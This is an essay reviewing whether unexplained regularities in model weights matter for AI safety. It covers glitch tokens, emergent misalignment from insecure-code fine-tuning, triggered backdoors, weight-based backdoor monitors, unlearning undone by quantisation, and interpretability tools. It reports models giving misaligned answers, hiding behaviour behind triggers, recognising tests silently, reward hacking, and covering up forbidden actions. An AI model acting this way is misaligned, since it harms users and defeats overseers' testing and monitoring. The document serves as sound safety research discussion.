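Researchers can publish most regularities in weights immediately. They should tell the developer first if publishing a finding would help someone harm users of a deployed system and the developer could do something about it. For example, a researcher might find a short text that crashes a commercial service by producing very large activations, or a pattern in a model's outputs that reveals private records from its training data.

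The thinking loops in Qwen did not meet this standard because the developer had already warned of them publicly. The finding that zeroing a few massive activations ruins a model's accuracy did not meet it either, because anyone who can zero activations already controls the model.

Open models are harder to handle because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. A private warning still gives the developer time to alert companies that host the model and to correct the next release, but a long delay before publication achieves less.

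Software security offers a reasonable precedent. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish even if the flaw remains unfixed. A fixed date prevents the developer from suppressing the finding. If the fix takes longer, the researcher can publish the regularity and the null models on time and withhold only the details an attacker would need.

Even when there is no danger, asking the developer about a strange pattern before publishing can help, because the developer knows the training recipe and may recognise a bug at once.

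## Judging whether a regularity matters for safety

Few regularities call for a private warning to a developer, because most have no known link to harm. People who claim such a link usually mean one of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the regularity exposes a failure in models in use, it provides a way to monitor for a problem, or it changes what people should expect of future models.

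| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It exposes a failure | Inputs or conditions that make a model in use misbehave, and how often they do so | A strange pattern in the weights with no known effect on outputs |
| It gives a monitor | Accuracy on new cases, the rate of false alarms, and a comparison with simpler measurements | A correlation in the networks where someone first noticed it |
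| It changes expectations | A forecast written down before the result, or the same effect in many different models | An explanation of a sudden change after it happened |

### Glitch tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe a failure they came across while studying the token vectors, or embeddings, of GPT models. They sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked for the token nearest to the centre of each one. The same few odd strings kept coming up, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", where they had expected words related to the rest of the cluster. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the shortest embeddings.

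A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins tried the strings on ChatGPT, which repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". When asked to repeat such strings, an older GPT-3 model gave evasions, unrelated words or insults ("You're a jerk"). They then ran all 50,257 tokens through the older model, narrowed them to a few thousand candidates, and used ChatGPT to reduce these to 374. About 241 were mostly fragments of ordinary words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so caused the really strange behaviour.

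Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that some tokens may have hardly occurred in training, so the models never learned how to handle them. OpenAI had built its list of tokens from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch Token Archaeology*, traced "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" and several others to the code behind an online shop, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the name of a Reddit user.

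*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned this guess into an automatic test. Many models have separate embedding matrices for reading and predicting tokens. In these models, if a token never occurs in training, its reading embedding gets no gradient, and only weight decay can change it, by shrinking it towards zero. An unusually short reading embedding is therefore a sign that the token may never have occurred in training.

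Models that use the same matrix for both purposes need a different test. Every training step lowers the scores of wrong answers, and a token that never occurs is always a wrong answer, so all such tokens receive similar updates and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo took the average embedding u of tokens known to be unused and measured how far every other embedding e was from it:

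distance = 1 − (e·u) / (‖e‖‖u‖)

Researchers prompted each model to repeat the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious values, and confirmed a token if its probability stayed below 1%. For OLMo, an open model, they could also count how often every token occurred in the training data, and the warning signs correlated closely with these counts. Testing only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175 tokens, 92% as many as the 191 confirmed by testing all 49,575 eligible tokens.

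The same study contains a natural experiment on the cause. GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B share almost the same list of tokens. The list's developers built it from the text they also used to train GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but OLMo was trained on different text. Out of 993 tokens tested in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 in GPT-NeoX, 14 in Pythia and 178 in OLMo. The models differ in other ways too, but OLMo's higher count fits the explanation that a mismatch between the two sets of text is the cause.

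Developers could act on this quickly. ChatGPT stopped showing the behaviour within weeks, and developers can now scan a model's vocabulary before release. The known harm is modest. Land and Bartolo warn that such tokens could break applications that process outside text or help someone bypass a model's safeguards.

### Emergent misalignment

The second well-known case is more worrying. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2026, *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions selected to show the effect,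 the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. In some models the rate was as high as 50%.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the request, so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. The code alone therefore does not cause the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant deceiving the user in the training examples. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers with the trigger but looked normal without it, so an ordinary safety test could have missed the problem.

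Emergent misalignment is a regularity in behaviour, which Betley and colleagues found by reading a model's answers. Other teams later looked for a cause inside the network. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a unit that is active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in a fine-tuned one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights by training them on bad medical advice instead of code. They also found that removing one direction in the residual stream reduced misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on other data.

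These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character that the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. Many narrow changes could make a model write insecure code, but a single broad change, towards a character who harms people, also fits every example. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports this explanation with evidence from model weights. It compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The test cases included emergent misalignment, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. It is still unclear why some models and datasets show a much stronger effect than others.

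### Does quantisation weaken safety training?

Outlier dimensions make quantisation harder, so they would matter for safety if quantisation made models less safe. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed models for toxicity, privacy, fairness and similar properties. Models with 4-bit weights did about as well as the originals, but 3-bit models were clearly worse. Removing half of the weights also made models worse.

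In the same year, Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can undo much of the effect of unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model forget certain material. With the unlearning methods that best preserved general ability, models retained 21% of the material on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding cancelled the change. For example, if the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

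Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. Most of the methods they tested for unlearning hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

None of this shows that outlier dimensions play a role. Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the rounding of weights, whereas massive activations mainly cause trouble when engineers round activations. Researchers could test for a link directly using the models that Sun and colleagues trained with and without massive activations. They could give both the same safety training, round their activations to 8 bits, and compare how often the models still refuse harmful requests.

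### Predicting privacy leakage from weight spectra

A hospital that lets researchers train models on patient records has to check that a finished model does not reveal whose records were used. The standard check is a membership inference attack, in which a tester tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The strongest attacks take a lot of computation, because the tester has to train dozens of similar networks to compare those trained with each record to those trained without it.

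Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for a sign of privacy leakage in the weights that takes less computation to measure. They trained 44 simple networks on small images and another 44 on a table of numerical data, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. Then they attacked each network using 64 comparison networks. They measured overall success by the AUC, the probability that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also measured the share of training records that the attack finds when it wrongly flags only one outside record in 1,000. An attacker who needs to be sure about particular people cares more about this second measure.

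The best predictor of overall success was the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by the largest one. For example, eigenvalues of 45 and 5 give a stable rank of 50/45 ≈ 1.1, and two equal eigenvalues give 2. The table shows rank correlations. The log α-norm combines the shape of the spectrum's tail with its scale. The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance.

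| Measurement | Overall success, images | Overall success, table | Strict measure, images | Strict measure, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

The correlation of 0.87 is less impressive beside the 0.77 that test accuracy reaches on the same images. Network width is also an obvious confounder. For a random square matrix, the largest eigenvalue is four times the average under the Marchenko–Pastur law, so before any training the stable rank is about a quarter of the width, or 128 for a width of 512 and 1,024 for a width of 4,096. Preen and Smith think that the stable rank mostly reflects the capacity of the network here. They compared it with accuracy and the generalisation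 gap but not with the number of weights, which would be even easier to obtain.

The stable rank fails on the strict measure because it has no correlation with leakage for images and a negative one for the table. When Preen and Smith tried to flag the networks with the worst leakage, the stable rank had an AUC of 0.67 on images and 0.29 on the table, so on the table it tended to rank safer networks as riskier. The log α-norm did better, with an AUC of 0.79 on images and 0.70 on the table.

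These figures are promising for a first study, but they do not yet justify using the metric as a monitor. Preen and Smith describe their results as correlations, and they did not test their fitted models on networks held out from the fit. α-based metrics have already failed to carry over from older image classifiers to current ones. A hospital could reasonably use the log α-norm to decide which models to test with attacks first, but not to approve a model without that test.

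### Reading backdoors from weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Testing outputs is a poor way to find one, since the tester doesn't know the trigger. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test of outputs can detect. A monitor that examines the weights directly would avoid this problem.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each (*Weight Oracles*, October 2026). They fed it the rows of each transformer's weight matrices as if they were tokens, along with a question such as whether the network has dead neurons. The training set contained about 4,400 networks, some normal and some with deliberate but harmless defects. None had backdoors. To test for backdoors, the team combined the answers to 13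 questions into one score.

The score had an AUC of 0.93 over five runs on the standard type of backdoor. It fell to 0.81 in a harder test with four backdoor types. The table compares the score with a statistic the team built by hand from the V and O matrices.

| Type of backdoor | Hand-built statistic (AUC) | Language model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
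| Trained to evade weight statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The hand-built statistic works on the backdoors it suits and is no better than guessing on the other two. The language model is more even, which is valuable when nobody knows what an attacker has done. (On the standard type, the paper elsewhere gives only 0.75 for its best hand-built statistic, so it is unclear which method is better there.)

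The training set contained no backdoors, but one of its harmless defects was close to one. This defect was a token that pushes the network towards a particular answer wherever it occurs. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, which makes the absence of backdoors less remarkable. They did not check whether a small ordinary classifier, trained on the same defects, would do as well as a language model.

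False alarms are the bigger obstacle. The setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 has a backdoor, testing 100 networks would produce about 0.94 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. It is also unknown whether the method can work on a model millions of times larger, because its weights would no longer fit into the language model's input.

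An earlier stage of the project shows why a monitor should be compared with simple baselines. The team tried to teach the language model to simulate a whole feed-forward block, but its accuracy never rose above 45%. A classifier given only the block's input scored 45.1%, so the language model was apparently also relying on the input and ignoring the weight matrices.

### Could progress measures warn of sudden capabilities?

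In networks trained on modular addition, restricted and excluded loss changed long before test accuracy jumped. If similar measures existed for dangerous abilities, a developer could notice one forming in time to stop training or prepare safeguards.

As far as the published record shows, nobody has used an internal measure to forecast a particular ability in a large language model and then watched it arrive. The main obstacle is still that researchers must first know the final algorithm. They might get around this by finding the algorithm in a small model that already has the ability, then looking for its first traces in a larger one. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found behind sudden gains in Pythia would be a good place to try this, although researchers have so far identified them only after the gain.

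Even a good measure could give only the probability that an ability will appear, not the date. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, success at long addition depended partly on the random seed. A developer would also need to know how often the measure rises without a new ability following.

Kabra and colleagues saw the kind of jump that such a warning would have to precede. While their language model was learning to multiply a matrix by a vector, its accuracy stayed at about 10%, or chance, for some 2,000 steps, then reached about 92% around step 2,200. They call this grokking, but "sudden gain" is a better description because every batch contained new random numbers, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. They do not report any internal quantity that changed before the jump.

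Scaling laws aren't enough to judge safety, because they don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, changed researchers' expectations even without a theory to explain it. Because it appeared in models from several developers, anyone who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task now has good reason to test its behaviour outside that task.

### Is unexplained structure a risk in itself?

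Some people think that a regularity matters for safety simply because nobody can explain it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a general version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that developers can discover a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, only by trying things out. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

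1. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test.
2. The structure inside the model determines what it does with the rest.
3. Nobody understands most of that structure.
4. Therefore nobody can rule out that a model will do something dangerous on an input that nobody has tried.

Random testing can bound a model's failure rate, but only on inputs that resemble the tests. If a model passes all n random tests, its failure rate p on such inputs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean tests put the rate below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't cover attacks, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Random tests also miss glitch tokens, for example, because almost nobody types them.

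Not every internal pattern affects what a model does. A linear network can lose its geometric continuity without any change in its outputs, and the "standing wave" in SmolLM2 came from the measurement. A model's internal structure as a whole does affect its behavior, but that gives no reason to suspect any particular regularity.

The claim that nobody understands the structure is becoming more debatable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If the hypothesis is right, the claim needs changing, but researchers who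 know what each neuron responds to are still far from knowing what billions of them will do together on a new input.

I think the conclusion is correct but weaker than it seems. Being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it is there, and developers can limit the damage in other ways, such as restricting what a model can access. The argument supports funding interpretability, but it is a poor reason to study heavy-tailed spectra in particular, because it applies equally to every unexplained pattern.

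### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, had changed over the previous year. The team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

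Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey also gives several reasons why safety work needs help now:

- Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
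- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to these decisions.
- Developers need to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which makes an odd contrast with how broadly the insecure code generalised.

The new tools mostly read activations, not weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second copy is trained with it to rebuild the vector accurately from the description alone. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying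 so. Since training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the team checked these findings with other methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a narrower tool, a classifier that detects an internal signal that accompanies attempts to cheat on a task.

Lindsey cautions that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, so they only supplement the reading of outputs. Shone and Dunlap's comparison supports this caution, since neurons they selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than ordinary trained classifiers. Lindsey's team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

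Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The team reported moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, the paper's first author, had led the work that decoded how a trained network does modular addition, which is still one of the most complete explanations of a trained network.

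After the change, these two teams will probably be less interested in an unexplained pattern in a set of weights unless it helps to detect or diagnose something soon. That policy is sensible for a company that has to release models safely, but it could miss things. Rumbelow and Watkins were not looking for a failure when they clustered embeddings, and a funder applying a strict 18-month test might not have supported them.

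### Remembered cases are a biased sample

Glitch tokens and emergent misalignment are poor evidence that odd findings often matter, because people remember these two because they mattered. Patterns that turn out to be harmless are rarely discussed afterward, and many never reach a paper. If researchers noticed 500 regularities and five had consequences for safety, the rate would be 1%, yet a list of famous examples would consist mostly of those five.

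The record is also incomplete in the other direction, because a developer may fix a failure without publishing it or without learning that it was part of a wider pattern.

A fair estimate has to start from a complete list of findings, compiled before anyone knew their outcomes. The papers accepted at the 2019 workshop on deep learning phenomena would be one such list. Someone could check each paper and record whether its findings later helped researchers expose a failure, build a working monitor or correctly predict something about larger models. Seven years is enough time for at least some of the findings to have proved useful in these ways.
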